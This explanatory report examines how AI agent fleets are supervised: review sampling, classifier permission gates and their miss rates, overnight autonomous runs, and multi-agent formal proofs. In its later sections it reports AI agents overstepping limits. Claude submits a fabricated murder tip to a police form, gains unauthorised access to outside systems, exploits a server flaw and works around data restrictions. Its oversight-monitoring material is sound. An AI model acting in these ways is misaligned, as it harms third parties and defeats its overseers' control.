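If one action in 50 is bad, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of containing no bad actions. A clean sample of 30 is therefore poor evidence that the agents are behaving well. A 95% chance of finding at least one bad action requires a sample of 149. If one action in ten were bad, 29 would be enough. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the fraction of actions that are bad.

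These numbers assume she recognises every bad action she looks at. If she caught only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she would need to inspect about 1,100 actions, nearly the whole week's total. She can measure her catch rate by having someone plant known bad actions in the stream, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. The paper also suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents whenever the queue exceeds that load.

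Sampling helps the programmer estimate the fleet's error rate but does little to stop any particular bad action. If she inspects 120 of her 1,200 requests and lets the rest through, the chance that her sample includes at least one of the 24 bad ones is about 92%. But on average it includes only 2.4 of them. The other 21 or 22 go ahead, and knowing the error rate doesn't undo the damage if one of them deletes the customer database.

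The reviewer uses the sample to decide whether the fleet may continue as it is, and a wrong decision either way can do harm. If the sample happens to miss the bad actions, a fleet that takes many of them runs for another week. But a strict rule also stops good fleets. If only one action in 200 is bad, a sample of 30 still includes a bad one 14% of the time, and halting every agent whenever that happened would waste a great deal of work. Sampling is best for actions that are numerous, similar and easy to reverse.

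### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code's auto mode hands most permission requests to another model. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and now lists it as the normal starting mode on every plan. In the design Anthropic described in March, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Everything else, such as shell commands, goes to a classifier. The classifier's quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first flags.

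The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation can't affect its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If no one is available, the run ends.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated the user's consent as broader than it was. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting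 the project's history.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, so a hurried person checking commands after the classifier would have added almost nothing, though a careful one might add more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

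Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more pull requests. Both comparisons could reflect differences in who chooses auto mode and for what work, and Anthropic has an interest in the results.

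In OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, the agent acts freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and a separate agent decides on any request to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues give a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, which a person would otherwise have had to review, and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

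In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of selected attacks that used hidden instructions to hijack an agent. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes attacks that delete or tamper with data, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real incidents. Auto-review also doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

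Users retain some decisions under both systems. They can write rules that forbid an action or, in Claude Code, require their approval for it even in auto mode. If Auto-review refuses an action they want, they can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer may still refuse it, and the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later. This keeps a mistaken override from spreading to other agents.

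Both reviewers judge mainly from what they can read, so, like people, they can miss a harmful program that a routine command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that first runs each command in a copy of the agent's workspace with no internet connection, then judges what the command did. If Caper refuses the command, it restores the earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval, 62.7% with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

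The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But Caper used the same model, and harm fell to 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, so the improvement came from seeing the effects. A typical review took about three seconds, far less than a person would need. A program that behaves differently on a later run could still get past Caper.

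One model that reviews every request has the same blind spots for every agent. If it misreads one kind of consent, 30 agents can make the same mistake on the same afternoon, whereas a person who catches the first case can warn the rest. The number of misses also grows with the number of agents. A hundred agents that each make a request every ten minutes make 24,000 in a 40-hour week. If one in 50 is bad and the reviewer misses 11% of those, about 53 bad actions go ahead. That miss rate is slightly better than the programmer's when she reads each request for a minute, but she could never have kept a hundred agents running.

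Permission to act also doesn't mean that the work is right. Cuadron and Gupta found that models asked whether code was correct gave the right answer 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A second model can take over many decisions about whether a command is safe, but on this evidence it can't yet be trusted to judge whether the code is correct.

How far the ceiling rises depends on why agents stop. If permission requests were the only reason, cutting them from 720 to three would increase the run time from ten minutes to 40 hours. If they account for half of all stops, eliminating them only doubles the ceiling. Auto mode also removes some of the remaining stops by encouraging Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Claude then has to guess what ambiguous instructions mean, though many developers want it to ask in those cases.

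## What nights and weekends are worth

Batching makes better use of a supervisor's working day but doesn't lengthen it. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that works round the clock can do at most 168/40 = 4.2 times as much as one that works only in office hours. The other 128 hours are four weekday nights of 16 hours each and a weekend of 64, from Friday evening to Monday morning.

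Gated agents do almost no work in those hours. Suppose a programmer leaves five agents running when she goes home at 5 p.m. If each needs her input every ten minutes on average, each works for about ten more minutes and stops, so together they do about 50 agent-minutes of work before she returns at 9 a.m. Five agents that could run unattended would do 80 agent-hours in the same 16 hours, about 96 times as much.

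If she spends all her working time for a week answering the gated agents, they do about 143 agent-hours of work while she is there and four more after she leaves. Five unattended agents would do 840, or 5.7 times as much. The longer hours account for a factor of 4.2, and the remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from not having to wait for her during the day.

An agent that needs a person now and then can still be useful at night if it stops rarely enough. If stops come at random, as in the machine repair model, an agent with an average run time of R does on average

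R × (1 − e^(−T/R))

hours of work during an absence of T hours.

| Average run time | Work by five agents in a 16-hour night | Chance that a given agent runs all night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.8 agent-hours | almost none |
| 1 hour | 5 agent-hours | almost none |
| 4 hours | 20 agent-hours | 2% |
| 16 hours | 51 agent-hours | 37% |
| 40 hours | 66 agent-hours | 67% |
| No stops | 80 agent-hours | 100% |

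Raising the run time from ten minutes to an hour would raise her ceiling during the day from five agents to 30, but her five agents would still be idle for 94% of the night. Keeping agents busy over a weekend would take even longer run times, because agents that stop every 16 hours on average would work for only about a quarter of the 64 hours.

She could also tell a blocked agent to put its task aside and start another. That would keep the five agents busy all night, but if each stopped every ten minutes, they would leave her 480 requests by morning. If she needs a minute per request to get the context and decide, as assumed earlier, answering them would take eight hours.

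### Filling sixteen hours

Five agents can fill a 16-hour night with five 16-hour jobs or 160 half-hour jobs. If they work five times as fast as an expert, each 16-hour job would take the expert 80 hours, about twice as long as the week-long tasks that recent models can reportedly manage. Each half-hour job would take the expert two and a half hours, and even the early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed METR's tasks of that length about 80% of the time. A model can therefore work all night without a long time horizon, provided it has enough independent tasks and can move from one to the next without a person's help.

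Mistakes also waste less time when tasks are short. An agent that misunderstands its task wastes half an hour on a half-hour job but may waste the night on a 16-hour one.

Someone still has to supply the tasks. If the programmer took two minutes to write each of the 160 assignments, she would spend more than five hours a day preparing for the night. A long backlog is practical mainly when the tasks take little writing, such as applying the same conversion to a list of files, or when the agent can choose its own next task.

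### What overnight runs have produced

In the best-known overnight runs, agents choose their own tasks. These runs use autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released in March 2026. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures its validation loss, which is its error in predicting text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code. Then it tries another change. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy said he wanted the research to make progress indefinitely without his involvement.

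*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, the changes made training 11% faster when applied to a larger model. The test on a larger model matters because an agent that scores 700 attempts on the same text will find some apparent improvements by luck.

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments in a single night. Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) adds that the resulting model scored higher than the company's previous one despite being half the size.

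Red Hat (2026), a software company, left an agent alone with one graphics processor (GPU) for 24 hours. The developers of SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on many computers, gave an agent 16 GPUs for a night. Both were demonstrating their own products. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) independently tested several models and search methods on the same task, running each three times for 24 hours of training time.

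| Run | Length | Experiments | Changes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 2 days | 700 | 20 | Training of a larger model 11% faster |
| Lütke | One night | 37 | Not reported | Score 19% higher |
| Red Hat | 24 hours | 198 | 29 | Loss 2.3% lower |
| SkyPilot | 8 hours on 16 GPUs | About 910, of which about 700 gave valid results | Not reported | Loss 2.9% lower |
| Ferreira and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 hours, three times | About 302 per run | Not reported | Loss about 1.4% lower on average |

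The independent runs confirm that an agent can improve the training code with nobody present, though by less than the two companies reported. The runs used different hardware and started from slightly different losses, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

The night can be well spent even though few of the changes were kept. A failed experiment takes about five minutes and gives the agent information about what to avoid, and the program discards the change without taking up anyone's time. Rejecting software takes much more human time when a programmer has to read it first.

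However, more hours on the same problem can bring smaller and smaller gains. In SkyPilot's run, about three quarters of the improvement came from roughly the first 200 experiments, and the last 200 added almost nothing. Red Hat's agent, which had one GPU and ran far fewer experiments, was still finding improvements in its final hours.

Accounts of overnight work in ordinary businesses are much vaguer. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story about the Japanese company Rakuten, its general manager of AI for business, Yusuke Kaji, says that Claude Fable 5 completed nuanced tasks while he slept. The story is marketing for the model. It is evidence that at least one large customer leaves agents running overnight, but it doesn't include how many tasks they completed or how many Rakuten accepted.

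### When the hours matter

Five agents working 168 hours a week do 840 agent-hours, and so do 21 agents working 40 hours. If the programmer can run 21 unattended agents during the workday, and has enough separate work and computing capacity for them, she gains nothing by running five around the clock instead. Night and weekend hours matter when she can't make up for them by adding agents during the day.

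One such case is a chain of experiments in which each result determines the next experiment. Suppose a project needs ten experiments of 12 hours each. If the agent runs only during eight-hour workdays, the experiments take 15 days. If it runs each experiment overnight, the programmer can use the result to choose the next one each morning, and the project takes ten days. Using ten agents wouldn't shorten the project, because nobody knows what the second experiment should be until the first has finished.

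Some researchers create such chains deliberately. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent runs only one experiment at a time, because running several makes it harder to tell which change caused which result. The researchers accept that this takes longer. SkyPilot's developers drew nearly the opposite lesson when their agent tested six model widths in parallel, saw the trend immediately and found an improvement that they think a one-at-a-time search might have missed. Whether a search has to be sequential therefore depends partly on how the researchers design it.

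Expensive equipment is a clearer case. A laboratory instrument that runs only during a 40-hour week is idle 76% of the time, and adding agents doesn't help if they all have to share it. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes agents that run an experiment, interpret it, record what they learned and start the next. One campaign to commission a nuclear magnetic resonance apparatus ran 151 experiments on live hardware in 20.8 hours, about one every eight minutes. Limited to office hours, it would have taken more than two and a half working days.

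Deadlines can also make weekend hours valuable. If work is due on Monday morning, a programmer on Friday evening has only the 64 hours of the weekend left and can't move the work to a later weekday.

In other cases the night adds little. If her backlog consists of 20 half-hour jobs, five agents finish it in two hours and have nothing to do for the other 14. Some limits on computing have the same effect. If she has a weekly allowance of 200 agent-hours, five agents use it up in 40 hours, and working at night only makes it run out sooner. But if the limit is the number of machines she owns, working at night uses machines that would otherwise sit idle.

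Renting more machines can make overnight runs unnecessary. In one eight-hour working day, SkyPilot's 16 GPUs reached a result that would have taken one GPU about 72 hours in a simulation. They used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72, which raises the cost from $144 to about $260 at the roughly $2 an hour that SkyPilot's developers assume. Modal, a cloud-computing company, similarly reports finishing about 40 runs in 40 minutes instead of three hours.

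A better search method can also make an overnight run unnecessary. Ferreira and colleagues found that conventional search programs matched the performance of an agent built on a smaller open model in about a quarter of the time, so a 24-hour run would take six hours.

### Night shifts and other time zones

A company could keep its gates and pay people to handle them at night. One post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. If each person is away for six weeks a year, the number rises to about 4.8, not counting any overlap between shifts.

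Five people who take turns supervising one fleet of five gated agents would get about 600 agent-hours from it in a week. If all five worked by day instead, each with a separate fleet, they would get about 716. Shifts therefore make sense only when work needs to continue through nights and weekends, as with a deadline or a shared instrument, or when there is too little separate work for five fleets.

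A company can keep work going around the clock without night shifts if it has offices about eight hours apart and each hands its work to the next at the end of its day. This arrangement is called follow-the-sun, and its difficulty is the handover. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, found that changes to software took about two and a half times as long when the work was spread over several sites as when similar work was done at one. The delay was associated with the larger number of people involved in each change.

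Answering an agent's requests involves less coordination than writing software together, so the penalty may be smaller. But a reviewer in another office still has to learn what the programmer wanted. If this lengthens each interaction from two minutes to three, an average of 2.87 of the five agents will be running, down from 3.58. A question that only the programmer can answer must wait until morning.

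Shared night cover is much more attractive when requests are rare. Suppose each agent runs for four hours between requests, and each request takes the night reviewer three minutes. One reviewer who is busy 60% of the time could keep 48 agents running, enough for nearly ten programmers with five agents each. If each agent ran for ten minutes between requests, the same reviewer could keep only two running.

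### A wasted night

An unattended agent that takes a wrong turn may do no more useful work that night, just like a gated agent that stops to ask. The earlier table therefore also applies to unattended agents, with the first column as the average time before a wrong turn. An agent that goes wrong once every 16 hours on average does about ten hours of useful work in a night, and one that goes wrong every four hours does about four. But unlike a stopped agent, an agent that has gone wrong keeps using computing time and can do damage. If someone checked every hour, each wrong turn would waste only about half an hour on average before it was discovered.

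Cerebras, a chip maker, lost a night this way. Its researchers asked an agent to find a way to run a very large AI model in a fifth of its usual memory. The agent instead began testing how little of the model it could use while keeping most of its accuracy, and it ran those tests in a way that saved no memory. Its notes from the tests then led it further off track over 12 unattended hours. What it learned was useful, but it was not what the researchers had asked for.

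The same researchers had no such trouble when an agent worked on Karpathy's original task, where each experiment started from a fresh session and had to meet a fixed standard. They got the stray agent back on task by giving each experiment its own folder, adding stricter and more frequent checks, and telling the agent directly what to focus on. Kaji describes the same danger with earlier models at Rakuten, where one wrong assumption at the start could spoil a run of five hours or a whole day. He says Fable 5 often notices such errors itself, before he would have pointed them out at two or three in the morning.

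People can take some precautions before they go home. In the physics campaigns, the agents' scoring method first has to give the right answers on known cases, and a baseline experiment tests the whole setup. The agent can't change the scoring method during the run, and an automatic script stops it from presenting a refuted result as a success. The programmer could also start her agents an hour before she leaves, which would expose many misunderstandings of the task but not mistakes that develop later in the night.

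### Errors found weeks later

When an error wastes a night of an agent's work, people find out the next morning only if somebody looks for the error. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

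Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

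Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Luck and the website's spam filter, which had kept the tip from investigators, prevented any harm during those weeks.

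An approval gate might have stopped the tip by giving a person a chance to read the invented testimony before it went out. But the lack of one doesn't explain why it took ten weeks to discover the tip. Neither does a night away from work, since staff could have found the tip the next morning. Anthropic has since added a validation step to future tests and turned off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

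Another error went unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of the model's actions. The search missed a set of transcripts that were not found until August, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January.

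Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than 70 years to read those 9.2 million. Finding an error late can therefore depend on software as much as preventing it does. A programmer with five agents has far less to read, but she also has accumulated work to check each morning.

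## What large unattended fleets have done

Some of the largest unattended fleets have worked in formal mathematics, where a computer checks an agent's work as soon as the agent submits it. The clearest comparison between two of them concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that a mathematician would skip.

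In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that dozens of Claude agents had formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds this to 30 hours.

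### How the agents divided the proof

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof still came from these attempts.

The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, give two reasons why giving all the agents the same files and letting them fill in the gaps works badly for a large proof. Whenever an agent changes one result, the computer has to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents editing the same file interfere with each other.

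Prove2Me stores the statement of a theorem separately from its proof. An agent that faces a hard theorem can publish several smaller statements and prove the hard one by assuming they are true. Any agent can then try to prove one of the smaller statements. The links between statements form a graph with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. Once agents have proved everything below a theorem, the platform marks the theorem as proved too.

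An agent looking for work can query the graph for open statements, so it doesn't need to remember the state of the whole project. It can also search plain-language descriptions of results that other agents have proved. The computer checks each proof against only the statements it relies on, so a new proof of one result doesn't require rechecking the others.

This arrangement lets agents work on a chain of steps in parallel. Suppose theorem C follows from B, and B follows from A. Once all three statements are fixed, one agent can prove C from B while a second proves B from A and a third proves A. But if B is false as written, the first agent has wasted its time. So other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that at about ten in the morning on the ninth day, an agent found that one statement was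 false. By one o'clock, the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to.

People did very little during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Occasionally they offered encouragement or commented on priorities. For example, Tianyi Peng, whose group built Prove2Me, asked the agents to finish one of the major intermediate theorems soon. The agents didn't have to wait for these remarks.

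The November fleet had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer it. One agent was the lead, with instructions to split up the problem, and the other 999 were helpers. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. An automatic grader checked each proof they submitted, and the lead received 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained. The agents still needed approval before running a command or editing a file, but it came from a classifier instead of a person.

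### Where the speed-up came from

Eleven days is 264 hours, so the November run was 8.8 times as fast if it took 30 hours and 9.2 times as fast if it took 28.7. Many things besides the number of agents were different.

| | August run, announced in September | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Duration | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | 13,200 if there were 50 agents | 28,700 |
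| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Material specific to this run | One-line statement of the theorem | 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof |

The larger fleet saved calendar time but probably used more agent-hours. The first fleet would have needed about 109 agents to reach 28,700 agent-hours in 11 days. Both totals in the table are upper limits because they include any time agents spent without a task.

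Output tokens are a better guide to how much the agents did. The first fleet wrote about 23 million tokens an hour and the second about 70 million, or three times as many. The second fleet also needed only a third as many tokens in total, and the two differences together account for the ninefold speed-up.

Having more agents directly explains only the faster writing, and perhaps only part of that, because Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. If the first fleet had 50 agents, the fleet of 1,000 was twenty times as large but wrote only about two and a half to three times as fast. Many of the 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check a proof.

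Several things could explain the saving in tokens. The newer model may have found shorter proofs. It also had 47 results it didn't need to prove again, and 60 statements that outlined a route the first fleet had to find in the mathematical literature. Martin calls the run a toy experiment. A proper test of fleet size would give 50 agents and 1,000 agents the same model, tools and starting material.

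Neither run measures the autonomy premium, because neither fleet had gates. As a rough estimate based on the earlier worked example, a person who can keep five gated agents running would need 5,740 hours, or nearly three years of 40-hour weeks, to get 28,700 agent-hours from them.

The cost is also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens, so the first run's output would cost about $300,000. At Fable 5.2's price of $40, the second run's output would cost about $80,000. These figures leave out the computers that ran Lean and the tokens the agents read, which can greatly outnumber the ones they write. In Xena's blog post *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for a human-led formalisation, wonders whether Anthropic spent more. His project has other aims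 too, including a guide to the modern proof that people can explore.

The first proof is correct. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the result passed two independent checking tools. Buzzard also ran one of them. But the code would be hard to maintain. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and 19% of the files needed individual repair when Anthropic moved the proof to a newer version of Lean. Much of the duplication came from proving each theorem in isolation, which also allowed so many agents to work at once.

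### Other large projects

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Meta that used many more agents than either Fermat run, but gave each a much smaller job. Over one week, 30,000 agents in total worked on formalizing a 500-page graduate textbook, at a cost of about $100,000. Some wrote formal statements, some proved them, and others reviewed the results or looked for problems. They proved all 340 theorems and definitions the researchers had set as targets. The agents also wrote unnecessary material, and began to clean it up only after the researchers changed their instructions.

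Outside mathematics, the results have been less complete. In early 2026, Carlini assigned 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). They worked for two weeks with permission requests switched off, and the computing cost just under $20,000. There was no lead agent, so each agent claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, finished it, merged its changes with the other agents' work and took another.

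Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests the agents used to check their work. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, passes 99% of most standard test suites and can build the Linux operating system. It also has serious defects. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The compiler also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs frequently broke parts that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but couldn't.

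At around the same time, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a long-running swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin judges the browser a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, critics also said the browser relied heavily on existing open-source projects. Cursor later returned to a task that had given its earlier swarm trouble, rebuilding the database program SQLite using only its documentation.

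### Why adding agents stops helping

Some parts of a project have to happen one after another. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest speed-up that N workers can achieve when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours. Five of those hours are work that has to be done in sequence, such as settling the plan at the start and testing the whole product at the end. The other 95 can be divided perfectly among agents, so p = 0.95.

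| Agents | Time to finish | Speed-up | Share of time the average agent is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 6.9 | 69% |
| 50 | 6.9 hours | 14.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 6.0 hours | 16.8 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 19.6 | 2% |

No number of agents can finish in less than five hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 20 times. Going from 50 agents to 1,000 saves less than two hours. Halving the sequential part instead would let 50 agents finish in under four and a half hours, sooner than 1,000 agents could before.

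Even a tiny sequential share of the work can limit the speedup from a very large fleet. If the first Fermat fleet had 50 agents, a sequential share of about 0.8% would be enough to explain why 1,000 agents wrote only three times as fast. This calculation only illustrates the formula, because idle helpers and slow proof checking could have had the same effect.

The limit applies to a single project, so a large fleet can still get much more done by working on many projects at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law as a counterargument. Under that law, extra workers are better used to do more work in the same time than to finish a fixed job sooner. With 20 projects like the one in the example, 1,000 agents could be split 50 to a project and finish them all in 6.9 hours. If all 1,000 worked on one project at a time, each project would take about 5.1 hours, and all 20 would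 take 102 hours.

Carlini's agents ran into the sequential limit when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Earlier, each agent could work on a different one of hundreds of failing tests. But compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Together they achieved little more than one agent could have.

Carlini solved this by making the task divisible, without changing the agents. A new test compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, and an agent could narrow it down further. Different agents could then repair different files at the same time, so extra agents were useful again.

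Agents can also finish their work independently but then have to wait to combine it. At Meta, every change went through a single queue, which tested it and merged it into the shared code. About 3,300 agents succeeded over the week, or one every three minutes on average. Many changes waited so long that they no longer fitted the current code, and the agents had to repair them and rejoin the queue. A queue like this limits a fleet just as a person answering requests does. If each merge takes two minutes, the fleet can complete at most 30 merges an hour, however many agents it has.

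Hardware can also limit a fleet. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 1,000 agents each had their own small virtual machine.

Agents also spend time keeping one another informed. A fleet of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 agents form 120 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. In a fleet of 1,000, agents can't all talk to one another. With a shared database they don't have to, because each agent reads and writes in one place.

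A lead agent reduces the number of conversations but can itself become a bottleneck. If the lead of the November fleet had spent one minute on each helper's assignment, handing out the first 999 would have taken almost 17 hours, more than half of the run. Letting helpers claim tasks from the database avoids much of that delay. The earlier formula for a person's fan-out also applies to an agent that supervises other agents, although the agent can answer faster and work around the clock.

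*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for such losses by adding a term to Amdahl's law for how efficiently agents coordinate. Any loss puts the speed-up below the figures in the table. The paper notes that agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the messages computers normally exchange, and concludes that dividing the task better or coordinating more efficiently helps far more than adding agents. Its formulas are order-of-magnitude guides and are not meant to predict the result for a particular fleet.

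### Experiments on the number of agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of language models. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance, which removed most of the need to coordinate and isolated the effect of the work's structure. Amdahl's law set a clear upper bound on the teams' gains. Tasks in which some steps depended on others gained less from extra agents than fully divisible tasks did, and highly sequential tasks gained almost nothing. A real fleet that has to divide its own work would presumably do worse.

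*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in which the agents worked independently, reported to a central agent, talked among themselves or combined these methods. The researchers ran 260 configurations in total, on six benchmarks with models from three companies, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Whether a team helped depended on how well its form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match made performance worse. Because the computing budget was fixed, the comparison shows whether dividing up a given amount of computing helps, whereas an unattended fleet usually gets its advantage by using more computing.

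In a study at NTT Research, the research arm of a Japanese technology company, adding agents eventually made a group's answers worse. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and the group has to agree on the country. In groups of 4 to 128 agents, accuracy rose up to 16 agents, levelled off at 32 and then declined, while the number of tokens grew with every agent added.

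Larger groups had more information but also more conflicting interpretations of it, and agents reinforced one another's mistakes. In one typical case, 16 agents agreed on the right country while 64 split between two answers. The best results came when a stronger model reviewed reports from weaker ones and made the final decision. The same arrangement with a weaker model making the decision did much worse.

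The peak at 16 is specific to this task, these models and the way they communicated, as Shaw acknowledges. The game also differs from the Fermat runs because all its agents were trying to settle one question by discussion, with no way to check who was right. Agents proving separate theorems don't have to agree, because Lean accepts a valid proof whatever the other agents think. The study is therefore a warning about fleets that decide by consensus, and has little bearing on how many agents can work on separate tasks that a computer can check.

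*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at building web applications, which is closer to ordinary programming. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to around eight agents, then more as it grew further. Some of the initial fall is natural, because each agent has a smaller share of the work. Because use per agent then rose, going from eight agents to 16 more than doubled the total number of tokens for the same application. These figures don't measure time, so a team of 16 might still have finished sooner.

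### What the successful projects had in common

Every project that produced a complete result had an automatic checker. In the Fermat runs, an agent couldn't pass off a wrong proof as a right one, and other agents could build on a proved theorem without rereading it. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, stricter automatic tests helped but didn't prevent all the breakage.

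The strength of the checker may explain much of the difference between the mathematical projects and the software. A proof that passes Lean has no remaining gaps, whereas a compiler can pass 99% of its tests and still produce slow programs or fail on untested projects. A browser has even more qualities that tests only partly cover, such as whether pages look right and respond quickly.

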